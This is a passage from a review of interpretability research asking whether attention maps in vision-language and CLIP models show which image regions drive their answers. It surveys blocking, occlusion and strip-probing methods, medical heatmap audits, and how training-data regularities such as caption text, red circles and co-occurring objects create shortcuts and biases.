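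Mann and colleagues attribute the difference to what happens after attention. Attention collects features from the image, but later steps determine what the features mean. In the layer where the correct answer gained most relative to the alternatives, feed-forward networks accounted for 48% to 82% of the gain. In one example, PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed a single tight cluster, and the correct answer gained in the early layers, but the model suppressed it around layer 14 and answered no.

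The model's state after these steps predicted correctness much better than the sharpness measures did. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about objects, a simple classifier reading one layer's vectors reached an AUC of 95.6 for LLaVA-1.5, 73.8 for PaliGemma and 97.1 for Qwen2-VL, where 50 is chance. The sharpness measures stayed between 50 and 51. A more complex classifier with access to all 32 layers of attention reached 72.5, so attention does contain some information about correctness.

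Entropy and the number of clusters can't distinguish an attention map focused on the dog's neck from one focused just as sharply on an empty wall, so the study doesn't show that the location of attention is uninformative. Sinks may also have obscured the result. LLaVA-1.5's attention became much sharper at layer 2, where Kang and colleagues found that sinks usually appear, and then hardly changed until the end.

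The drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret by itself, because hiding a random 30% of a picture lowers accuracy somewhat. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) compares hiding random regions with hiding the same number of regions that received the most attention. On V*, the benchmark of small objects in large photographs, the model it tested scored 83.8% with nothing hidden, 77.7% with random regions hidden, and 36.5% with the most-attended regions hidden. Attention was a good guide to which regions this model used, but its developers had trained a component to find relevant regions.

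### The right region and the wrong answer

If a model attends to the evidence and still answers wrongly, an attention peak on a region is not enough to show that the region's content determined the answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) measured how often this happens, using a dataset in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, this region received much more attention than the rest of the image, even for questions that the models got wrong.

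They suggest two reasons. The language model may default to an answer that is familiar from text. In one example, a model invented a link between "Logitech" and "nano receiver", which probably occur together often in its training text. The model may also underuse the relevant part of a crowded image, as language models do with long documents.

Their remedy highlights the parts of the image that the model attends to. They use about 100 marked examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the evidence, and average the attention from those layers. If a patch has more than ten times the attention of each of its neighbours, they replace its value with the neighbours' average. They then smooth the map, lay it over the image and ask the model the question again. This improved accuracy across the model families, so the models had probably failed to use information in the highlighted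 regions.

Removing isolated patches is reasonable for this purpose, because visual sinks are often isolated. But it would also remove a peak on a watermark that covers a single patch, so a map cleaned this way is a poor tool for finding small dataset artefacts.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports a related failure with altered pictures, such as three-legged animals and changed flags and car logos. In the examples shown, Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the altered detail while answering, but gave the answer it had memorised for the usual version. The bias is in the model's knowledge and does not show in the attention map. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also describes cases where the model attends to the right region but gives it the wrong attribute in the text.

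### Blocking attention inside the model

Instead of hiding part of the picture, researchers can stop the model from attending to it. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, point out that the usual way of doing this leaves a gap. It blocks attention only from the token that the model is currently generating, which they call lazy blocking:

αₜⱼ = 0 for every image token j

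where t is the current token. Earlier text tokens may already have collected the information, and token t can still get it from them. Total blocking closes this route by setting αᵢⱼ to zero for every token i that comes after the image.

One study tested LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL models on a task with two unrelated parts: naming the fruit in a photograph, then solving a written arithmetic problem. Attention to the image peaked when the models named the fruit and fell when they gave the number. Blocking the image at that peak badly disrupted the answer. The models sometimes guessed a likely answer from language alone and sometimes denied that there was an image. Smaller models sometimes mixed in content from the arithmetic problem, and stronger ones sometimes recovered later in the response.

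These experiments blocked the whole image. Testing whether the model uses a copyright notice would require blocking only the tokens in the corner where it appears. Even completely blocking those tokens in the backbone would not remove information that the vision encoder had already copied to other image tokens.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows that blocking attention heads can make them seem unused even when they carry the information the model needs. In its task, the model has to find a place in the image and report the letter there. A group of 32 attention heads reads the letter at the colon just before the answer. When the researchers let only these heads and one earlier token attend to the image, the model gave the expected letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when they used random heads instead. When they blocked these heads, the model still gave the expected letter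 in 88.2% of cases, because tokens earlier in the prompt had also read it. The heads were therefore nearly sufficient for the answer but seldom necessary.

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, distinguish two properties of attention heads that researchers often treat as one. A group of heads is necessary if the answer gets worse when those heads are blocked from attending to the image. It is steerable if forcing the heads to attend to one region shifts the answer towards that region. Kadir and Sonntag selected 12 groups of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention each head gave to a known target, varying the type of request, the pictures and the tokens whose attention they measured.

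To test necessity, they blocked each group's attention to the image in a multiple-choice question about a photograph. They compared the loss with the loss on a photograph that showed none of the options:

N = (P − P_blocked)_matching − (P − P_blocked)_unrelated

where P is the probability of the correct option. If blocking merely upset the model in general, the two losses should be similar and N close to zero.

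N depended strongly on the tokens used to select the heads. It was about 0.12 for the two groups of heads selected by attention from the words of a request such as "Find the truck". It was close to zero for all four groups selected by attention from the last token of the prompt, and for random heads from the same layers. Many attention maps use the last token, so they may emphasise heads that this model does not need.

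However, none of the 12 groups steered the answer better than random heads from the same layers, and the steering scores of individual random groups ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. This weakens an earlier result in *Gaze Heads* (2026), where answers followed the steered panel of a comic strip 83.1% of the time. According to Kadir and Sonntag, that study compared its heads with only one random group, which is not enough to tell whether they steer answers better than random heads do.

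Two other studies found heads that seem necessary for the model's performance. In examples from *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), blocking 20 selected heads removed the attention from the target object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place. In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), disabling 20 heads reduced the share of captions that a second model judged accurate from 83% to 66%. But it is hard to know how much of such a loss is general damage to the model without many comparisons against random heads.

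*Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that faithfulness can also vary from one image to the next. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites this paper for cases in which no attended region is necessary on its own. A single faithfulness score for a model would hide such cases.

### A bias with its cause outside the image

Vision-language models often answer yes regardless of the question. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) traced part of this tendency in LLaVA-1.5-7B to attention that goes to "system tokens" instead of the image. These are the tokens before the image, such as the start marker and the fixed instructions, and they often receive more than 70% of all attention.

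They set the attention to the system tokens to zero in the last eight of the 32 layers and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had. If the system tokens have 70% of the attention, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image ends up with about 67% and the question with 33%. When the attention to every image token grows by the same factor, each token's share of the image attention stays the same in the first edited layer, so a map drawn from that layer would look the same before and after the edit, even if the edit changed the answer.

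The model had answered yes more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where only about half the correct answers were yes. Moving the attention reduced the excess of yes answers and beat the alternative methods on five of six benchmarks. The benchmarks consist of pairs of similar questions, one with the answer yes and the other no. On Winoground, which tests word order in captions, the share of pairs with both answers right more than doubled. Switching from always answering yes to always answering no would not have raised this share.

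Removing attention from the system tokens without reassigning it had little effect, so the benefit came from increasing attention elsewhere. Moving it to the question usually worked better than moving attention to the image, which suggests that too little attention to the image was not the main problem. The results also fit Kang and colleagues' redistribution, which took attention from text sinks as well as visual ones.

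MME, a broad benchmark that includes recognising films, artworks and landmarks, was the exception. The model answered "yes" less often there too, but its accuracy did not improve. Chan and colleagues suggest that late attention to system tokens makes the model rely on a coarse representation of the input, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to distinguish two captions that differ slightly.

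The experiment shows that attention to system tokens helps maintain the bias in this model, but not where the bias came from. Earlier researchers had suspected that it came from training data with too many questions whose answer is yes. Even if they were right, no peak in an attention map of the image would reveal it.

### An audit of medical models

A heatmap over a chest X-ray can look convincing when it is bright near the heart and the model has reported an enlarged heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, checked such maps in three ways.

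They measured whether attention overlapped with boxes that radiologists had drawn around the finding, and compared this with boxes that were shifted sideways, placed elsewhere at random or resized. An attention map that is bright over most of the chest will overlap with almost any box, so overlap is informative only if it is greater for the true box than for the others. For 643 images from another collection, they measured how much of each map lay inside a radiologist's exact outline.

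The third check was an occlusion test. They divided the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, filled one patch at a time with grey and ran the model again, which took 256 runs per case. The effect of each patch was

δ = m_original − m_occluded

where m is the model's margin in favour of its answer. They then computed the rank correlation between the effects and the attention weights. A faithful map should have a clearly positive correlation, provided that the model uses the image at all.

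They tested three versions of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, along with the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two of the MedGemma versions had extra training to make their answers more consistent when someone rephrased the question. The boxes and the occlusion test gave these results:

| Model | Correlation of attention with occlusion effect | Share of occlusion effect in the box | Share of attention in the box |
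|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, a few layers retrained | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

MedGemma's attention overlapped less with the true boxes than with any of the three kinds of control box. At most 22% of the attention in any of its maps fell inside the exact outlines. LLaVA-RAD was the only model with a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image in 99.1% of cases, so its attention could hardly show which part of the image determined the answer.

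The negative correlations are small, and on a second collection of X-rays MedGemma's were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. This suggests that attention was a poor predictor of the effect of hiding a patch, rather than that it favoured unimportant patches. The maps averaged attention from the last text token over all heads in layers 10 to 20. Kadir and Sonntag's results suggest that maps from selected heads or question tokens might have done better.

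CheXagent, a model specialised for chest X-rays, does not provide this kind of attention map, so the researchers hid the areas inside the radiologists' boxes and compared the effect with that of hiding random areas of the same size. The two effects were indistinguishable on one collection of images, but on another, hiding the boxed areas had a much larger effect. A model can therefore rely on the right region for one set of images and not for another.

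As controls, the audit used two ordinary classifiers trained on X-rays, with Grad-CAM maps. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe them as passing all three checks. The figures they give cover the test with exact outlines and a related one that revealed pixels in order of their brightness on the map. In both tests, the maps did better than shuffled or random ones, so the measures can detect a map that marks relevant places.

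The gap between the controls and the vision-language models is smaller than the labels "pass" and "fail" suggest. One classifier had 20.9% of its map inside the outlines, slightly less than MedGemma's best result of 21.4%. In the test that revealed pixels, the classifier beat a random order by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. The control boxes and the occlusion test are stronger evidence against the medical heatmaps than the contrast with the classifiers.

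### Hidden patches make unusual images

Hiding a patch in an occlusion test adds something to the image as well as removing information. The model may never have seen a grey square in the middle of a lung during training, so a change in its answer could be a reaction to the square and not, as the test assumes, to the missing information.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a direct example, although it measures attention rather than answers. An attention head in a chest X-ray model concentrated on annotations in the corners of the images. When the researchers covered the annotations with the average grey, attention to the lungs rose almost eightfold, but attention to the corners also rose, because the grey patches stood out against their surroundings and drew the head's attention themselves.

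They then used inpainting, which fills the area with texture that continues the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner now fell in 158 of 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by an average factor of 1.52 in images where the annotation had been drawing attention, and was almost unchanged in the others, with an average factor of 0.99. Someone who had used only grey filling might have concluded that the annotation was not responsible.

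A common precaution is to hide random areas of the same size as well, which shows how much damage any covering does. Another is to repeat the test with grey, blur and inpainting, which shows whether the result depends on the filling. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this, and none of the fillings they tried made their correlation positive. A realistic inpainted filling may add a new clue, however. Researchers can also retrain the model on partly covered images so that these are no longer unusual for it, but they are then testing a different model.

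None of these precautions solves the problem of redundancy. Suppose a model can recognise a horse from either its head or a copyright notice. Hiding only one leaves the other available, so the answer stays the same and both regions appear irrelevant. Hiding both would reveal the dependence, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and 256 patches already form 32,640 pairs.

### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* avoids much of this problem by showing the model small parts of the image instead of hiding them. It uses only the model's answers and leaves attention out entirely. The method has three steps:

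1. Cut the image into K horizontal strips and, separately, K vertical strips.
2. Show the model each strip alone and ask whether it contains the thing in question, such as "a truck". Record the probability of "yes" relative to "no".
3. Give each cell of the K by K grid the product of the probabilities for its row and its column:

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) · pⱼ(column)

If the model's probability of "yes" is 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. If the column's probability is only 0.1, the cell gets 0.09. With K = 8, the map needs 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for hiding each cell in turn and running the full image once.

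The researchers tested the map in two ways. They asked the model to point at the object and checked whether the map was bright there. They also covered the brightest eighth of the map with grey and counted how many correct answers changed, on the text-reading benchmark TextVQA and on GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B were:

| Map | Match with the model's pointing (AUC) | TextVQA answers changed | GQA answers changed |
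|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 82.4 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 64.9 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 65.6 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, one selected layer | 38.0 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random | 48.6 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Blurring the area instead of covering it with grey gave almost the same results on TextVQA, so the grey squares themselves do not explain the differences. The map made from a blank image was flat, as it should be.

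*AnswerMap* concludes that attention fails both tests, but the result depends on the task and the model. Covering the regions with the most attention changed more than twice as many TextVQA answers as covering random regions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention matched the model's pointing better than chance, with an AUC of 63.4. Zhang and colleagues found that the layer also matters in Qwen3-VL-8B.

The method also works with closed models that provide the probabilities of their first answer token, and the researchers ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. When the picture contains two matching objects, the map also wrongly marks the two empty cells where the row of one object crosses the column of the other.

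A more basic limitation is that judging a strip is a different task for the model from judging the whole picture. If a copyright notice alone were enough for the model to report a horse, the strips containing the notice could make that corner of the map bright. But if the notice had this effect only when the picture also showed a meadow, the effect might not appear in any single strip. The strips are also unusual images, and a horse cut into eight thin bands may be hard to recognise. With more than six strips in each direction, the map agreed less well with the model's pointing, and with 40 most of the agreement was gone.

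## Attention patterns learned from the training data

The fourth premise of the argument that an attention peak shows bias is that the model depends on the bright region because of a regularity in its training data that is not part of the task.

Researchers can search the training data for the pattern, compare models that learned from different data, or train new models on data without the pattern. A search gives the weakest evidence because even a rare pattern appears many times in a large dataset. For example, a pattern found in 0.001% of two billion pictures appears in 20,000 of them. Comparing models is more informative if the behaviour is stronger in models whose data contain more of the pattern, but those models usually differ in other ways. Retraining gives the strongest evidence if the new data differ from the old only in the pattern.

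Most studies that trace a model's behaviour to its training data measured answers or similarity scores, or produced relevance and Grad-CAM maps. Few examined attention weights, so linking an attention peak to the training data usually takes an extra step.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

*Cure or Poison?* found that the deep layers of CLIP's encoder concentrate on lettering. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, looked for the origin of CLIP's sensitivity to text in the captions it learns from. They ran a text-recognition program over LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web, and computed the share of each caption's words that also appear in its picture:

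rate = |caption words ∩ visible words| / |caption words|

For example, a poster with the words "Keep calm and carry on" and the caption "Keep calm and carry on poster" has a rate of 5/6.

The program found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and in about 61% of those, the caption repeated at least one visible word. Over the whole collection, 15% of caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% counting near matches. CLIP learns to score a picture higher with its own caption than with other captions. If the caption repeats the words on a poster, CLIP can do this just by recognising the text.

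Lin and colleagues measured how much CLIP's scores depend on visible words by painting over the text in pictures and filling the gaps from the surrounding pixels. The average similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas shaped like another picture's text, it fell only to 0.326. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from losing the words rather than from damaging the picture.

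The high rate in LAION is partly circular evidence, because LAION's developers kept only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP, which already favoured visible text, scored at 0.28 or higher. In Conceptual 12M, which was collected without CLIP, 37% of pictures contained text and 6% of caption words were visible in the picture. Captions that repeat visible words are evidently common on the web anyway, but CLIP's filter probably made them more common in LAION.

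OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION, also responds more strongly to text than OpenAI's original CLIP. On plain images of a single printed word, its average similarity to that word was 0.368, compared with 0.317 for the original. The two models also differ in the amount of training data, so this comparison alone cannot show that repeated words caused the difference.

The retraining experiments are much better evidence. Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP models with the same settings on different selections of three million LAION pairs. They tested the models on ImageNet by choosing the category name that best matched each picture:

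| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% |
| No visible text | 22.8% |
| All with visible text | 7.1% |
| Visible text, but no caption word repeated | 19.3% |
| At least 30% of caption words visible | 3.1% |
| All caption words visible | 1.2% |

The model trained only on pictures with text was better at matching printed words than the models trained on random pictures or pictures without text, but much worse at recognising objects. When the captions did not repeat the visible words, however, accuracy was almost as high as with randomly selected pictures. This suggests that repeating the words in the captions matters more than having text in the pictures.

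The selections also differ in subject matter, since many pictures with text are book covers or advertisements. This could explain part of the loss on ImageNet, but it less obviously explains the better reading. Reading ability did not rise steadily with the share of repeated words, possibly because captions with a high share tend to be short.

Lin and colleagues then trained a larger model on about 100 million LAION pairs in which the program had found no text. It scored 0.163 on printed words, roughly half the score of OpenAI's CLIP. The smaller dataset does not seem to fully explain the difference, because a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from another collection scored 0.268. The model trained on filtered pairs was less accurate than OpenAI's on ImageNet, at 52.6% compared with 63.3%, but it was trained on only a quarter as many pairs.

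The ability to read text in images is often useful. BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, scored 19.1% on TextVQA, which tests questions about text in images, after pretraining on three million pictures with text, compared with 13.7% after pretraining on pictures without text. On general questions about photographs, it scored lower after pretraining on pictures with text (68.9%) than on pictures without text (71.2%).

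These experiments, together with the evidence that CLIP's attention concentrates on lettering, make it plausible that training data causes text peaks. They don't prove it, because Lin and colleagues compared the retrained models' scores rather than their attention maps. The experiments also suggest that the cause could be captions that repeat visible words, rather than text that often appears in photographs of a particular subject. A model that learned to read from such captions could attend to a copyright notice on a horse photograph even if no horse photograph in its training data had one.

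### A logo on garbage trucks

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found a similar sensitivity to text when they examined which parts of two pictures make CLIP treat them as similar. CLIP turns a picture x into a vector Φ(x), and the similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their vectors. The researchers explained it with BiLRP, an extension of the relevance method LRP to pairs of pictures:

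Bᵢⱼ = Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) · Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′))

Here Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) is the relevance of region i in the first picture to entry k of its vector, and Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′)) is the same for region j in the second. A large Bᵢⱼ means that regions i and j together account for much of the similarity.

For two pictures of garbage trucks, the most relevant regions included a logo with text in the lower left corner of both. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models that learn from pictures without captions, relied on the trucks instead. To test the effect on answers, Kauffmann and colleagues used each model's vectors to classify eight kinds of truck, and then inserted the logo into every test picture:

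| Model | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without its most text-sensitive features | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

All the models used the same ResNet-50 design. The small loss in the network trained on labels is consistent with the weak effect that Anders and colleagues found for a garbage-truck watermark on VGG-16. Removing the features most sensitive to text in an early layer almost eliminated CLIP's loss (second row), which supports the explanation that the loss came from CLIP's response to text.

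Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such errors come less from the data than from the learning method. CLIP has to match pictures with text, so features such as lettering and faces are useful to it. SimCLR and Barlow Twins have to recognise different crops of the same picture, which favours whatever is in the middle. On pictures of fish, both often relied on the people in the photograph. When the researchers kept only test pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

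CLIP also learned from different pictures and had captions, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data. Lin and colleagues kept the method the same and changed the data, and reading ability changed. The text sensitivity most likely comes from both, because the matching task makes visible words useful only if captions often repeat them.

The logo case also involves two sets of training data. CLIP's sensitivity to text came from its original training, but the association between this logo and garbage trucks could come from the ImageNet pictures used to train the final classifier. An investigator who searched only one set could miss part of the explanation.

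Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 classifier on vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. All the positive X-rays came from a small collection on GitHub, while 2,552 of the 2,720 negative training images came from a large US archive. Using BiLRP, they found that PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar because of text-like annotations on them.

The classifier correctly labelled every test image from the archive but wrongly labelled 40% of the 25 negative images from GitHub as COVID-19. The GitHub sample is small, but the result fits the explanation that the classifier partly learned to recognise the source of an X-ray, and the uneven sources are easy to verify in the data. Retraining with positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals would be a stronger test.

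### Red circles

People often draw a red circle on a photograph to point something out. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that CLIP responds to this mark much as a human viewer would. They had CLIP match the names of body parts to points on photographs of birds. It matched 46.5% of the names correctly when a red circle marked each point, compared with 15.8% when they cropped the photograph around the point and 8.2% expected by chance.

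The researchers describe this as directing the model's attention, but they measured matching scores, not attention weights. The circle clearly affects the output, but matching scores don't establish whether it also produces a peak on the map.

"What does CLIP know about a red circle?" examines whether CLIP could have learned to focus on circled regions from its training examples. The researchers trained a detector for drawn marks, ran it on six million pictures from YFCC15M, a subset of CLIP's training data, and inspected the 10,000 with the highest scores. Only 70 had such marks, about 0.001% of the six million. At that rate, CLIP's full training set of 400 million pictures would contain about 4,700. The detector probably missed some marked pictures, and some of the marks it found may not be red circles.

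If these pictures are the source of the dependence, a rare pattern can be enough to produce one. Someone who looked only for common regularities would dismiss a few thousand marked pictures among 400 million. But the rarity also makes the match less convincing, because almost any kind of picture is likely to turn up a few thousand times in a collection of that size.

A comparison of models adds some support. On the bird task, with the same mark placement and an extra step that made the matches consistent, a large CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs matched 47.9% of names, while a comparable one trained on YFCC15M matched 15.0%. However, a large OpenCLIP model trained on two billion LAION pairs matched only 33.9%. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that filtering LAION for attractive pictures removed many marked ones, but they did not search LAION to check. Larger models also did better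 than smaller ones trained on the same data, so the number of marked pictures cannot be the only factor.

If CLIP learned from marks that people draw, red circles should work better than unusual marks. Circles averaged 33.5%, compared with 28.3% for arrows, 24.1% for squares and 21.5% for crosses. Red circles had a small advantage, averaging 36.4% compared with 34.3% for green ones, but results for each colour varied by about four or five points with the size of the circle.

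The marks also triggered a social bias. Shtedritski and colleagues had CLIP label people with positive descriptions such as "honest person", neutral ones such as "person", or criminal ones such as "thief". In one large CLIP model, adding a red circle raised the share of people labelled as criminal from 29.8% to 47.9% on photographs from COCO, and from 63.9% to 80.9% on synthetic faces. The share rose on both sets in all four transformer versions. In a convolutional version, it rose slightly on COCO but fell by about five points on the synthetic faces.

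The researchers hypothesise that the cause is news reports that use red circles to mark suspects and missing people. One of the three marked pictures they reproduce does have a caption about a man with a gun, but they did not train a model without such pictures. The evidence for a link to the training data is therefore much weaker than for repeated words in captions, even though the effect on the output is large.

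### Babies, cans and fire hydrants

Objects that often appear together can also create a shortcut. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, used an object detector to find what else was in ImageNet pictures. For each class, they calculated how much CLIP's accuracy depended on the presence of another object s:

δ(s) = accuracy with s − accuracy without s

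The largest differences they list for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP were:

| Class | Other object | Difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | 62.1 |
| Can opener | Can | 45.2 |
| Eraser | Hand | 18.5 |
| Whistle | Ring | 15.2 |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | 8.4 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 69.1 and 69.2 for pacifiers.) Grad-CAM maps for pacifiers often highlighted the baby's face, which supports the idea that CLIP relied on the baby to recognise pacifiers.

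Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to babies and pacifiers appearing together in ImageNet. However, they tested CLIP on ImageNet, whereas OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures from the web. Babies and pacifiers probably often appear together in those pictures too, but the ImageNet pattern cannot establish that. In CelebA, another image collection, few of the men have blond hair. This well-known pattern affects models trained on CelebA, but it did not reduce CLIP's accuracy on blond men.

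The class names are another possible explanation. CLIP chooses between texts such as "a photo of a baby pacifier" and "a photo of a water bottle", and a picture of a baby could match the first because that text contains the word "baby". The same could happen with "can opener" and "pencil sharpener". This would be a real weakness in CLIP, but it could arise without any pictures of babies with pacifiers in the training data.

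The comparison also uses different photographs. A pacifier photographed without a baby may look unusual or be hard to see for other reasons, the same problem as with the hurdles in the horse photographs. Removing the baby from the same photograph would be a better test.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's final projection layers on only two classes, baby pacifiers and water bottles. With an ordinary classification loss, accuracy on the harder group of pacifier pictures rose from 30.8% to 96.2%, yet the Grad-CAM maps still focused on the baby's face. Their own method reached the same accuracy and moved the maps towards the pacifier. The test set had only 50 pictures per class, but the result suggests that a map can still concentrate on a suspicious region after the gap in accuracy has disappeared.

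In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in models that answer questions. They used GPT-4 to suggest up to 32 objects likely to appear with a target, then removed suggestions that shared a word with the target's name, which avoids the problem with "baby pacifier". An object detector then ranked real pictures by how clearly they contained each suggested object, or cue.

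For every target, the researchers asked whether it was in the picture, using the 50 or 100 pictures at either end of the ranking and three wordings of the question. They did this separately for pictures with and without the target, and reported the cue with the largest gap. On COCO, the averages were:

| Model | Target present: yes, with cue | Target present: yes, without cue | Target absent: yes, with cue | Target absent: yes, without cue |
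|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Qwen3.5, from 2026, still shows the effect. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported hydrants that weren't there seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

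Choosing the largest of many gaps exaggerates the average gap, since some cues will look influential by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with random rankings and concluded that the gaps were not just noise. People agreed with the detector about whether the cue was present in 93% of cases sampled from COCO and 90% of those from ImageNet. But the test compares different photographs, so the gaps may also reflect other differences between streets and warehouses.

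The researchers also removed the target's patches before they entered the vision encoder. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing COCO object in 35.3% of pictures with the cue and 15.1% without it. Both rates are much higher than the rate for natural pictures without the object, probably because the altered input was unfamiliar, though the hole might also have revealed the object's outline. The model answered yes for 5.5% of completely black pictures, so some of its false reports did not depend on anything visible.

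A simple classifier trained on the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors had a recognition gap of about 6 points on HardImageNet, a collection chosen for its strong cues, and Qwen2-VL had a gap of 5.9 points. Hosseini and colleagues infer that the encoder itself is biased. But the classifier was also trained on HardImageNet images, so it could have learned the bias from them, although gaps remained for nearly all classes when the researchers changed the composition of its training set.

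None of these tests measured attention or searched the models' training data. GPT-4's suggestions show which objects plausibly occur together, not how often they did in a particular model's training data. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify root causes. Their results are good evidence that context affects answers, but attributing that effect to training data is still an inference.

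### Large objects and first words

CLIP also has preferences based on an object's size rather than its identity. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) found that its image encoder favours larger objects and its text encoder favours objects mentioned first. They tested this with pictures whose contents they could control, including SimCO, a collection of about 85,000 computer-generated pictures that each show two to five objects from a set of 17, such as cubes, mugs and stars. CLIP matched pictures to captions much less accurately when the researchers changed the size of the objects or the order of the words.

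Controlled pictures have an advantage over comparisons between photographs. If a cube gains influence when it is enlarged, the frequency of cubes in the training data cannot explain the change. Abbasi and colleagues trace both preferences to CLIP's training by analysing LAION and how the preferences develop during training.

Object size and caption word order may be linked because people tend to name the most prominent object first. A model could then match many pictures to their captions by comparing the largest object with the first noun. But the model's preference for large objects could also come partly from its design, since a larger object covers more image patches. An analysis of LAION can show that size and word order are correlated in the data, but separating the effect of the captions from that of the design would require training the same model on captions with shuffled word order.

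*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) comes closer to such a test for text. It points out that CLIP learned mostly from short, simple captions describing the main objects. Longer captions, whether written by people or language models, usually begin with a sentence that summarises the picture. According to the paper, this summary acts as a shortcut during training and concentrates attention on the opening sentence. Its proposed solution, DeBias-CLIP, removes the summary sentence from the training captions.

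This case links attention to a specific regularity in the data and changes that regularity. However, the attention is over the words of a caption, so it cannot by itself explain why attention concentrates on part of an image.

### Men, women and their surroundings

Social bias can come from a person's surroundings as well as their appearance. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied a captioning model trained on COCO images with about three men for every woman. The model used the wrong gender for 34.1% of women but only 4.2% of men. It also exaggerated associations in the data. Human-written captions used male words for 40% of people with motorcycles, while the model used them for 81%.

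The captioner had no attention map to inspect, so Burns and colleagues used Grad-CAM and an occlusion test, which covers one square of the picture at a time, to see which parts of the picture affected the words "man" and "woman". On a test set with equal numbers of men and women, the square with the largest effect fell on a person in 42.8% of cases, compared with 21.3% for a random point. The model therefore used the person to some extent, but often depended more on something else. In one example where the model chose the wrong gender, the Grad-CAM map was bright on a laptop.

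Retraining the model with women and men equally represented, to test the data explanation, hardly reduced its errors. The error rate rose from 12.8% to 12.9% on the original test set and fell from 19.3% to 18.3% on the balanced set.

The training data could still be responsible despite this result. Burns and colleagues point out that equalising the total numbers of women and men does not remove associations between gender and particular objects. Kitchen pictures, for example, had 0.946 women for every man. If the training pictures had the same ratio, showing pictures of women three times as often to equalise the totals would produce about 2.8 women per man in kitchens, making a kitchen a stronger clue that the person is a woman.

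In the earlier doctor and nurse example, rebalancing helped because it weakened the association between gender and the label. Retraining can test whether a pattern comes from the training data only if it changes the regularity that the model uses. For captions, this would mean balancing men and women for every relevant object and combination of objects, which is hardly practical.

Burns and colleagues instead changed what the model learned from each picture. Their method, Equalizer, covers the person and penalises any difference between the probabilities of the two gender words:

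penalty = |P(woman) − P(man)|

When the person is visible, a second penalty encourages the model to make the correct gender word much more likely than the wrong one. The model can still use a neutral word such as "person".

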